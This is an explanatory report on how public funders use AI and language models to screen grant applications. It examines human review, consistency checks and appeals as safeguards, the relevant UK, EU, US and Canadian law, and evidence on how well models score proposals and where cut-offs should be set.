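# Human review, consistency checks and appeals as safeguards on AI screening of public grant applications

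## How public grants are decided and where AI screening comes in

A grant is money that a government body or a foundation gives for a stated purpose without requiring repayment. Governments distribute some grants by formula, for instance by population or crime rate, and award others by competition, in which applicants submit proposals and the funder chooses among them. Several public funders now use artificial intelligence (AI) at some stage of that choice, or in deciding which existing grants to re-examine. An AI screen is software, usually a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots), that scores or sorts applications before or alongside human reviewers. A flag is the screen's recommendation that the funder reject an application or re-examine a grant.

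Funders have three main ways to catch the mistakes that AI screens make: having people review the flags, checking the output against earlier decisions, and hearing appeals from applicants who think the funder got it wrong. How much each can catch depends a good deal on the stage at which the funder uses the screen and who makes the decisions at that stage.

### From application to termination

A competition starts with an eligibility check. Staff check whether the applicant is the kind of organisation that may apply, and whether the proposal is complete and arrived on time. If a proposal to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) fails this check, the program officer who runs the competition returns it without review.

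Experts read the remaining applications. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research in the US, three assigned reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores. A panel then compares the applications. According to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?*, the panel generally discusses only the top half, then every member gives a score and NIH averages the scores. An advisory council does a second review, and the leadership of the relevant NIH institute makes the final decision, according to Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* (2025).

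Reviewers advise, but officials decide and can disagree with them. At the Justice Department, where reviewers' scores are not binding, a former head of the main grants office passed over two organisations with high scores and funded two with low ones. One of the low-scoring groups, a Nevada organisation called Hookers for Jesus, received $530,190 over three years, according to CBS News' *DOJ to stop using outside experts to help vet competitive grant applicants*. In August 2026, NIH proposed giving its officials more discretion too. They would no longer see an application's final score, only which of three categories it fell into, Mondaq reported.

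In a December 2025 staff memo, NSF (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews per full proposal from three to two and allowed program officers to recommend an award without any panel discussion. It also ended panelists' right to ask for discussion of a proposal that the program officer had set aside. Panelists could previously use that right when they thought the reviewers had misjudged a low-scoring proposal.

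After making an award, agency staff monitor the grant by comparing spending and progress with its terms. The agency can also terminate a grant early. Early termination used to be a minor part of the process, but the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency claims to have terminated well over 15,000 grants. Software is used at this stage too, and some of it is very simple. In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, researchers allege that NIH screens new and existing grants for 235 keywords on subjects such as diversity and vaccines. According to the complaint, as described in Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers sue NIH alleging unconstitutional grant screening process*, researchers must reword or modify flagged projects or risk termination. A keyword list is not AI, but it also produces flags that someone has to decide how to handle.

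### What counts as an error

A false rejection occurs when the screen rejects an application that full expert review would have ranked high enough to fund. A false pass occurs when the screen lets through an ineligible or weak application. False rejections are harder to notice because nobody reads the application afterwards, so nobody at the funder has reason to suspect a mistake. A false pass goes on to reviewers, who will probably notice it and lose only a few hours.

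Errors in applying an eligibility rule are usually easy to identify. A clerk with the file can check whether a proposal met the deadline, for example. But the NSF memo added an eligibility rule that requires a judgement about quality. It allows a proposal to be returned without review if it has "insufficient content to permit effective merit review", even if all the required parts are there. A screen that applied this rule would need a different kind of checking from one that counted pages.

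There is no agreed right answer against which to check a judgement of merit. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined the scores that experts had originally given to 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same applications averaged 0.24, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means an identical order. If scores follow a bell curve, an application that one reviewer puts in the top fifth has roughly a 30% chance of being in a second reviewer's top fifth, compared with 20% by luck alone. Panel members, who score later in the process, agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.38.

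Yusuf also ran six LLMs on the same applications. The best one correlated with individual reviewers at 0.19, nearly as well as the reviewers did with each other, and with individual panel members at 0.14, much worse than the panel members did with each other. All six were openly available models of modest size, and stronger ones may do better. However, even a perfect measure of what the reviewers have in common would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.49, the square root of their 0.24 correlation with each other, because the rest of each score is that reviewer's own taste or noise. A low correlation with a single reviewer is therefore weak evidence of whether the screen or the reviewer was wrong.

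Discussion does not always resolve disagreements between reviewers. The Croatian Science Foundation asks reviewers to reconcile widely different scores, but its appeals committee found in September 2026 that average scores sometimes still differed by six or more points afterwards. Srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte* reported that in some cases a single low mark on one criterion, in a pattern such as 5, 5, 2, made the whole application fail.

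Agreement among reviewers would not settle the question either. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary projects on AI-driven news. One studies a language with few speakers, for which no dataset or agreed measure exists, and the other studies a widely used English-language system, with data and early results in hand. A panel could reasonably judge the second more feasible every time, and the first language would stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A screen that learned from such decisions would match the panel's and have the same bias. The definition of a false rejection given above has this problem too. It uses expert review as the standard because funders have no better one, so it measures departures from what experts would have decided, which may differ from the correct decision.

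### Why funders want help

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, received 24,172 applications in 2025–26, 35% more than in 2019–20. Its awards fell by 53% in two years, from 7,606 in 2023–24 to 3,567, and the share of assessed applications that won money dropped from 27% to 19%. UKRI says awards fell because it committed less money up front, paused some funding opportunities and had reached the end of a spending cycle. A surge in applications does not explain the fall, since the number UKRI assessed also went down over those two years, by 32%. Over a longer period, however, UKRI (2025) found that assessed applications had doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25, to 30,550, while awards rose by 3%. Those figures come from an older series, which still counted ineligible applications to UKRI's business arm.

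Other funders have seen steeper growth. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected figures from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025, so most of the growth came in the final year. Increases ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think generative AI is a likely cause. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet determine how much of the change is due to AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). A study of 5,700 confidential US proposals and 131,000 funded ones found a sharp rise in LLM use since 2023, along with more generic ideas, according to Times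 Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

In the RoRI analysis, the share of applications below the funders' quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. At the 2025 rate, a screen that removed only the clearly weak applications would spare reviewers one in twenty. To save them more work, it would have to choose among competent proposals, which is where experts disagree. CRANE, which ran a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, used AI to reject half the applications before a human saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, it agreed to reassess all the rejected applications, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

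The supply of reviewers is also a problem. According to Reed's *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (2026), NIH lost 379 review meetings during the 43-day US government shutdown of autumn 2025. Those meetings would have brought together more than 15,000 reviewers to assess 27,000 applications, or about five critiques per reviewer if each application had three reviewers. NIH rescheduled quickly, but while it had first scaled back review because of the shutdown, it then did so because of the volume of applications. In September 2026 it had more than 35,000 applications under review for its next round, with small-business applications still to come. The previous record was 33,640. Its panels will discuss 30 to 35% of applications in most meetings instead of the usual half, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). In *Apply Responsibly* (2025), NIH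 also limited how many applications one investigator may submit, on the grounds that AI makes mass submission easy.

The Justice Department is choosing to have fewer expert reviewers. It confirmed to CBS News that it plans to end its decades-old program of outside peer review for competitive grants, which the outlet's sources said would happen in autumn 2026. A spokesperson called peer review inefficient and said outsiders may lack insight into the administration's priorities, but did not cite the number of applications. The department's own grant managers will take over the reviews, although their main office has lost several hundred employees. Staff temporarily did this work in 2025, many without relevant expertise, and sources described the result as chaotic. The plan does not involve AI, but it leaves fewer experts to catch errors in any AI screening the department might later adopt.

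### What agencies use now

The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration uses AI to check the documents of existing grants for anomalies, delays and compliance problems, and to produce quarterly performance reports to compare with the original award requirements. According to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*, the agency says that all findings are advisory and that staff make every decision.

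*Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department also uses AI, according to one of its officials, to deepen background checks on people and organisations that apply for research grants. The checks come after staff have narrowed the field to promising proposals, and they cover the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Staff use them to find links to Chinese Communist Party leadership or Russian oligarchs, including links through several layers of venture capital. The official did not name the model or say how many grants the department had checked, and the tool is missing from the department's latest public inventory of AI uses, according to The Vanguard USA. Outsiders therefore have no official description of what a person must verify before a flag counts against someone.

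NSF comes closest to automating the eligibility stage. The December 2025 memo told program officers to make the most of automated tools, especially those that identify proposals to return without review. NSF's AI inventory also lists a language model that sorts proposals into eight budget areas, such as clean energy or microelectronics. A mistake by that model would put a proposal in the wrong budget area, which is much less serious than rejecting it.

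The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has so far only piloted AI for monitoring grant spending. It distributes about $77 billion a year and wants an invoice or contract for every payment a grantee makes, which AI would analyse. HUD tried the tool on 10 grantees and aimed to launch it on 30 September 2026, although its acting finance chief acknowledged that month that procedures for the wider grants system were not final, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*. He gave the example of one grantee paying $1 a foot for lumber and another paying $10, and said both numbers may be right. The tool can find the outlier, but someone who knows the two building sites has to judge whether anything is wrong. HUD promises that a person will make any final determination.

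ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, is piloting LLMs much earlier in the process. In two programs, one on AI for research and one on AI for heart patients, it uses them to organise and summarise the short "solution summaries" that applicants submit first. Human experts remain responsible for all evaluation and decisions, according to ARPA-H's near-identical statements, *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* and *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews*. In the first program, ARPA-H then encourages or discourages a full proposal from each applicant, and strongly recommends that discouraged applicants stop. This is not a formal rejection, so they have no decision to appeal, but an applicant might well give up because the expert relied on an LLM summary that left out the best part of the idea.

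The tool at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is only a plan. OMB's director, Russell Vought, told a House hearing in 2026 that the office was working on technology, including AI, to see more broadly what the government funds. A member of Congress had asked about flagging grants that do not fit the administration's agenda. Vought said that agency officials would still make the decisions, that he did not think anyone had a contract to build the tool yet, and that it had flagged no grants so far, FedScoop reported. An error would be harder to define for this tool than for any other on this list, because whether a grant is "misaligned with the agenda" is a political judgement that changes with each administration.

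Outside the US, *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) reports that UKRI will start by trialling AI on past applications, and that the "la Caixa" Foundation, a private funder in Spain, has used AI to score proposals before review. The Estonian Research Council also plans a test. According to ERR News' *Prorector*, the University of Tartu's vice rector for research objected that the council had not said what task the AI would perform or how it would fit with expert review. She also pointed out that human experts declare their conflicts of interest and risk their reputations, and that an applicant may struggle to challenge a decision if nobody can tell what considerations led to it.

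### Funders that forbid reviewers to use AI

Some agencies are adopting AI, but two of the largest research funders restrict how their reviewers use it. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) has barred peer reviewers since June 2023 from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH repeated the ban in July 2025, and as of August 2026 there was no sign that the notice had been withdrawn. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023), which was still on its website in May 2026, is narrower and prohibits reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to a generative AI tool that the agency has not approved.

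These bans leave room for AI screening because both rest mainly on confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished idea into a public chatbot loses control of where it goes. A system that the agency runs on its own servers largely avoids that problem, and NSF said in the same notice that it would keep evaluating AI for use by its staff. Keeping the data in-house does not ensure that the output is any good, however. The bans are also hard to enforce. Srednja.hr reported that the Croatian appeals committee said it had reasonable grounds to suspect that some reviewers had written their reviews with AI. Such use is a problem for any funder that relies on human reviewers as an independent check on AI screening.

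### The three safeguards

Human review comes first. A person reads the flagged application and can return it to the competition, a step called reinstatement, which should catch false rejections before they take effect. Consistency checks compare the screen's output with past decisions, similar cases or its own output on a second run. They should catch errors that no single file would reveal, such as marking down every application from one field or scoring the same proposal differently on different days. Appeals come last and should catch the remaining false rejections, provided that applicants learn enough about the decision to contest it. Catching false passes depends on the first two safeguards and on the ordinary reviewers who read the applications later, because no applicant appeals against being let through.

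## What the law asks of human review, reasons and appeals

An applicant's legal right to any of these safeguards depends mainly on whether the applicant is a person or an organisation, and on how much a human did before the funder decided. Data protection law gives the most specific rights, but only to people. Rules written for AI cover different cases. Older public law rules cover almost everyone who applies to a public funder, though they often require less.

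### Decisions made by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, there must be safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in, to give one's view and to contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes European guidance that the human must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

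Funders can stay outside Article 22 by having a person decide. The "la Caixa" Foundation designed its screen this way. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the algorithm only recommends removing a proposal, and human experts are free to confirm or revoke the recommendation. Unflagged proposals go on to peer review as usual, so the foundation saw no need for extra oversight of those.

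Article 22 may apply even when a person formally takes the decision. In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, Article 22 could cover a funder whose staff almost always follow the screen's score. However, the case was about loans, and its application to grant scores is untested.

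### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Organisations may now generally leave significant decisions to software if they provide safeguards. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

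The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can do so by regulation. For now the most detailed test is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to the ICO, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
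- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants this for every decision about a person. Spot checks do not count, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system does not count either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did. A nominal review, in which someone signs the decision without examining the case or being able to change the result, would clearly fail. The criteria set no minimum reading time, so it is less clear how the ICO would judge an official who opens each of 300 flagged files for a minute.

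Human involvement has to come before the funder applies the decision. The CRANE cybersecurity call would fail this requirement because AI rejected half the applications before a human saw them. The reassessment promised later could correct mistakes, but it would not make the original decisions less automated.

Software that only applies a rule set by a human does not make a decision in this sense. The ICO gives the example of a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a machine apply the rule. Software that rejects late applications is similar, because a human has already decided what happens to them. But software that assesses whether a proposal has enough substance to deserve review makes its own evaluation.

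If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the funder to tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the explanation must cover what influenced the particular decision, not just describe the system in general. The funder has one month to act on a request, or three if the case is complex. That could be too slow for a competition whose panel meets six weeks after screening, unless the funder holds back some money.

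A stricter rule applies to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. For example, an applicant might explain a gap in her publications by describing an illness. If the screen takes that passage into account, the funder cannot leave the decision to software unless she explicitly consents or a narrow public-interest condition applies.

A funder that properly reviews every flag owes none of the four Article 22C safeguards, because they apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Funders therefore have a reason to describe their process as human-led even when it isn't. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found something similar in recruitment, where many employers called their tools decision support although there was often no meaningful human involvement. An auditor should check what reviewers actually did with each file.

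The ICO's guidance is still a draft. The law firm Edwin Coe expects the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### Organisations have no data protection rights

Data protection law protects "data subjects", meaning living people. According to its preamble, the GDPR does not cover data about companies and other legal persons. The formal applicant for a grant is often a university, charity or business, so this gap affects many applications. For example, a university that loses a £2 million project because of an AI score nobody read has no rights under Article 22 or its UK replacements.

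The scientist who wrote the proposal might have some rights. Her CV and publications are personal data, and the legal definition of profiling, which the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) quotes, includes automated evaluation of a person's "performance at work". A screen that scored her track record would probably be profiling her. If her job depends on the grant, she could also argue that the rejection affects her about as much as a refused job application would. The funder could reply that its decision was about the university's proposal and affected her only indirectly. Her argument is stronger when the screen scores her as well as the project, but neither the UK Act nor the ICO's draft settles the matter.

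The decision also has to be significant. The ICO's examples include refusing a public benefit and affecting someone's employment or educational opportunities, but they do not include research grants. A decision on a fellowship that pays a salary would very likely qualify, while one on a £500 travel grant probably would not, at least for an applicant who could easily pay for the trip. If a funder cannot reliably tell which applicants a decision would seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to all of them. Data protection law does not require a funder to treat organisations the same way, although doing so would be simplest.

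### Is a grant a public benefit under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose. Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being "high-risk", as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rule.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, Article 86 gives people a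 right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision if it significantly affects them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a), the closest to grants, covers systems used by public authorities or on their behalf to decide whether "natural persons" qualify for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Organisations are again not covered. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that point 5(a) does not cover a system assessing companies' claims for reimbursement of costs, because the claims do not come from natural persons.

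For individual applicants the question is unsettled, though I would not expect most research grants to count if this reading holds.

The Commission describes the people concerned as typically dependent on the benefit and in a vulnerable position towards the authority. Its examples are healthcare, social security, housing support, childcare and similar services, with no mention of research or project grants. It also excludes tax remission, even though that helps people financially. But the Commission calls its list illustrative, and the list includes employment and training services. The underlying test, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, is whether people need the benefit to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. A hardship grant for heating a home would fit that description well. A competitive award for a physics project would not, and a stipend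 for an unemployed graduate falls somewhere in between.

AI screening for a salaried fellowship may fit better under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including filtering job applications. If winning the fellowship means getting a job at the host university, a screen that filters the candidates looks much like a recruitment tool.

If a grant does fall under point 5(a), a screen that only flags applications would still be high-risk. The Commission's draft treats a system that flags benefit claims for a human to investigate as high-risk, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It makes an exception for software that summarises medical reports for an official who must review the relevant information before deciding. A funder could try to use that exception for a tool that summarises proposals, but not for one that recommends rejections.

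The guidelines are still a draft with no formal timetable for adoption, and they will not be binding even when finished, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Only the Court of Justice can settle the interpretation. The EU has also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Arthur Cox sets out. For systems that public authorities are already using by then, the deadline is August 2030.

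### Instructions to agencies in the US and Canada

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, that includes effects on "an individual or entity's access" to education, employment and other programs, or to critical government resources or services. The word "entity" covers universities and charities. A grant competition seems to fit "other programs", although the definition does not mention grants.

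For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and, where appropriate, offer people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can use an existing appeals process if it works for AI-supported decisions. An agency must stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risks.

A lot depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted. A score that eliminates an application before anyone reads it would surely meet that test. The Labor Department says its AI findings on grants are advisory, so it could argue that its tool does not meet it. Agencies make this classification themselves, and outsiders will struggle to check it when a tool is missing from the public inventory, as the Transportation Department's background-check tool is. A rejected applicant would also have difficulty enforcing the memo in court, because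 it is an instruction from the White House to agencies.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, applies to federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in administrative decisions. Before using a system, the department must assess its likely impact and assign it one of four levels. The assessment considers the economic interests of "entities" as well as individuals, so it covers organisations too. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, but software may decide alone at levels I and II. A system that screens grant applications might well be rated only level II, since a rejected applicant can try again next year. Applicants would still be entitled to an explanation and to information about how to challenge the result.

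### Why public law covers cases that AI rules miss

The courts' long-standing rules for decisions by public bodies apply whether the applicant is a person or an organisation, and whether or not the funder used software. In the UK, a court can set aside a decision if the official ignored something relevant, relied on something irrelevant or reached a result that no reasonable authority could have reached. An official who adopts a score without knowing what produced it will have trouble showing which considerations the funder took into account.

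Officials also must not apply a policy so rigidly that they stop using discretion. In the leading UK case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A funder with an automatic AI cut-off and no way to make an exception would be in a weaker position than the ministry.

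Public law is less helpful on reasons. UK courts have not recognised a general duty to give them. In 1993 the Institute of Dental Surgery challenged a research rating that had reduced its funding, and an English court refused to require reasons because it saw the rating as a matter of academic judgement. Courts have since widened the duty in other areas, and a funder that relied on software would find it harder to claim the deference due to expert academics, but an applicant could not count on winning that argument. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, including to organisations. National funders in the EU follow their own country's administrative law.

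In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to briefly state its grounds when it denies a written application, and it lets courts overturn decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it first probably violates both that standard and the constitutional right to due process. It cites Michigan's automated fraud detection for unemployment benefits, which accused nearly 40,000 applicants with an error rate of 93%. The article is about benefits, which eligible people are legally entitled to receive. Applicants in a discretionary grant competition usually have no such entitlement, so the due process argument is much weaker for them. The argument about arbitrary decisions applies better to grants, but it also has limits, because courts leave some choices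 about how to spend a lump sum from Congress to the agency.

These rules apply to public bodies. A private foundation such as "la Caixa" must comply with the GDPR but would rarely face judicial review of its funding decisions.

### One rejection, three applicants

Suppose a public funder's AI screen gives three applications low scores. An official approves the whole list of rejections without opening a file. One letter goes to a university that wanted a project grant, one to a researcher who applied in her own name for a salaried fellowship, and one to a charity with four employees. Their rights depend on the country:

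| Funder | University and charity | Individual fellow |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Public law | Public law and the Article 22C safeguards |
| EU member state | National public law | National public law and GDPR Article 22; AI Act rights unsettled |
| US federal agency | Administrative Procedure Act; OMB's rules if the score was a principal basis | The same |
| Canadian federal department | Public law; explanation and information on recourse under the Directive | The same |

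In the UK, the fellow is in the best position. The official's approval was not meaningful involvement, and losing a salaried post is probably significant, so she can demand an explanation and have a qualified person review the decision. If the official had read her file properly, the fellow would not have those rights, but she could still ask for a copy of the personal data the funder holds about her.

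The university would have to rely on public law. It could argue that the official never exercised any discretion, and ask a court to set the decision aside. In England and Wales, it would have to act promptly, and within three months at most. If it won, it would normally get a fresh decision, which could be another rejection. Its lead scientist could try arguing that the screen had profiled her.

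The charity has the same legal rights as the university but probably no lawyer on staff, and going to court could easily cost more than the grant is worth. A freedom of information request to the funder for the screening criteria costs little, but the charity's realistic chance of getting the decision changed depends on whether the funder runs its own appeals process.

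## Deciding what the AI may reject and where to set the cut-off

A funder setting up an AI screen must first decide what the AI may judge. Rules that need no interpretation are the safest choice. CRANE, the UK cybersecurity network whose AI screening caused a backlash, had several in its call document (CRANE, 2026). Proposals for up to £10,000 were limited to 1,500 words and those for up to £50,000 to 4,000 words, each member could lead only one proposal, and CRANE would not consider late proposals. Ordinary software can apply rules like these, and mistakes are easy to prove.

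Some competitions already reject applications automatically on such grounds. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, on the UK government's website, describes a scheme in which applicants review each other's proposals. Anyone who submits their reviews late automatically has their own application rejected.

Automating formal checks probably saves reviewers little work, because staff can already do them quickly. A funder that wants far fewer applications to reach its experts has to use the AI to screen for merit, where mistakes are much harder to prove.

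A ban on AI-written applications is a less formal test than it looks, because software can't reliably tell who wrote a text. Geraint Rees, who analysed the growth in application numbers with James Wilsdon, says that attempts at detection produce "a huge number of false positives", according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

According to Times Higher Education, Rees and Wilsdon suggest that AI could instead compare an applicant's record with the claims in the application and shortlist people whose records match. Staff could check many mismatches against a publication list, so these errors would be easier to find than errors in judging the quality of an idea. But a new researcher has little record to compare. Trattner and LaRosa raise this problem with Rees and Wilsdon's wider proposal to judge applicants more on their past work,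 although they acknowledge that the pair suggest protections such as ring-fenced funding.

### Advising, ranking or rejecting

The funder must next decide how to use the screen's output. If the output is only advisory, reviewers see the score but still read the application, which saves them little time but lets them overrule the screen. If the screen ranks applications, the funder can give some more attention than others, for example by assigning three reviewers instead of one. Letting the screen reject applications saves the most time, but a mistaken rejection stands unless somebody reviews the application.

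Francesco Osborne of the Open University leads a project to test AI on past UKRI applications, with about £200,000 from UKRI's Metascience Unit. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* lists four roles for the AI: removing low-quality proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the opinions of human reviewers, and scoring individual criteria such as originality. Only the first role takes applications out of the competition. If a model acting as a third reviewer badly misjudges a proposal, its score still makes up only a third of the average.

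Yusuf and colleagues, including Osborne, think AI might help identify the weakest proposals for fast rejection. They would consider accepting its decisions without human review only in exceptional cases, such as emergency funding, grants too small to justify experts' time, or competitions that would otherwise use a lottery. Even a weakly predictive score is more accurate than a lottery, but it could rank the same kind of applicant last every year, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance each time.

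UKRI is giving its staff more power to reject applications than it gives AI. It planned eight changes to grant assessment from October 2026, as part of an effort to halve processing times by 2031. UKRI says one change is a test in which staff do an initial sort and may reject applications at that stage. Its work on AI will start with the trial on past applications.

### How well language models rank applications

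The study by Yusuf and colleagues is the best evidence so far on whether a screen could judge merit in a general research competition. Its 2,267 applications came from four UK calls in 2023 that were open to any topic, two run by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

The applications were confidential, so the researchers had to work on a secure system controlled by UKRI, with no internet connection. They could use only models that anyone can download, and they chose small and medium-sized ones because the largest need expensive equipment. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also tested two models that work through a problem in steps before answering, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, each with 32 billion parameters.

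The models saw only two sections of each application, on the project's vision and approach, although their instructions also asked them to consider the sections on the team, budget, ethics and data management. Each model scored each proposal up to ten times, using a long and a short set of instructions with five variations in wording for each. The researchers then averaged the scores. If a model gives a proposal four points four times and five points once, the average of 4.2 suggests that the proposal is slightly better than a typical four.

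Gemma 3 27B did best. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, which made it somewhat less informative than one more human reviewer would have been. Two individual reviewers correlated with each other at only 0.24, but an average of several reviewers contains less noise than one reviewer's score, so it is easier to predict. If three reviewers correlate with each other at 0.24, a fourth would correlate with their average at about 0.34.

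The researchers also estimated that, if the reviewers' average was correct, the model would pick the better of two applications 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The model did worse at predicting panel members' scores, with a correlation of 0.17 between its scores and their average. Panel members' scores correlated with each other at 0.38, but part of that agreement may come from seeing the reviewers' scores and comments beforehand, which the model did not. Panel members also scored only shortlisted applications, which are harder to tell apart because the weakest have been removed. Even so, the model's ranking was no help in predicting two of the three sets of panel scores for one ESRC call, where the correlations were 0.00 and 0.02.

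### A score or a rank as the cut-off

A funder could reject every application that scores below a fixed number, or reject a fixed share from the bottom of the ranking. A fixed score has some advantages. The funder can judge each application on its own as it arrives, and doesn't have to reject any if all of them are good.

The models' scores make this unsafe because they are high and close together. In the second ESRC call, human reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 on a scale of 1 to 6, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.83. Gemma 3 27B's scores averaged 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.23 when it was given the long instructions, and 4.71 with a standard deviation of 0.33 when it was given the short ones.

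Suppose the funder rejects every application that scores below 4.5. If the scores follow bell curves, that rule would reject about 69% of the same set of applications using the reviewers' scores, 26% using the model's scores with the short instructions, and under 2% using the model's scores with the long instructions. A funder that improved its instructions halfway through a competition could change the rejection rate more than tenfold without meaning to.

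Yusuf and colleagues point out that funders can convert the model's scores to the human scale. To do that reliably, funders need human scores from similar applications, and last year's applications may not be similar enough. With the same model and instructions, the average score was 4.61 in one ESRC call and 4.86 in the other, a large gap when scores are so close together.

A rank cut-off avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how high the model's scores are overall. The funder also knows in advance how many applications will be left to review. But a rank cut-off always rejects some applications. In the RoRI figures, only 5% of applications fell below the funders' quality threshold in 2025. At that rate, rejecting the lowest fifth would remove three adequate applications for every inadequate one, even if the screen ranked them perfectly.

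Ties are another problem, because an average of ten whole-number scores can only vary in steps of 0.1. Roughly 50 of the 524 applications in the first EPSRC call would share the score at the edge of the lowest fifth. With a single run, most applications would probably get a four or a five, and the model could hardly rank them. A funder that uses a rank should average many runs and let through every application tied at the cut-off.

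### What a cut-off costs

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and rejects the 200 that the AI ranks lowest. The correlation of 0.26 gives an estimate of how many of the reviewers' top 100 it would lose, under three assumptions:

- The AI's scores and the reviewers' average scores both follow bell curves, and the link between them is equally strong for good and bad applications.
- The reviewers' average is the right answer.
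- Nobody checks the rejections.

The top 100 applications average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the reviewers' scores. With a correlation of 0.26, the AI would place a typical one only 0.26 × 1.75 = 0.46 standard deviations above its own mean, with a scatter of 0.97 around that point. The application would be rejected if it fell in the AI's lowest fifth, which begins 0.84 below the mean. It would then be at least 1.30 below its expected position, or 1.34 times the scatter, which happens about 9% of the time on a bell curve. Repeating the calculation for each position in the top 100 also gives about 9%.

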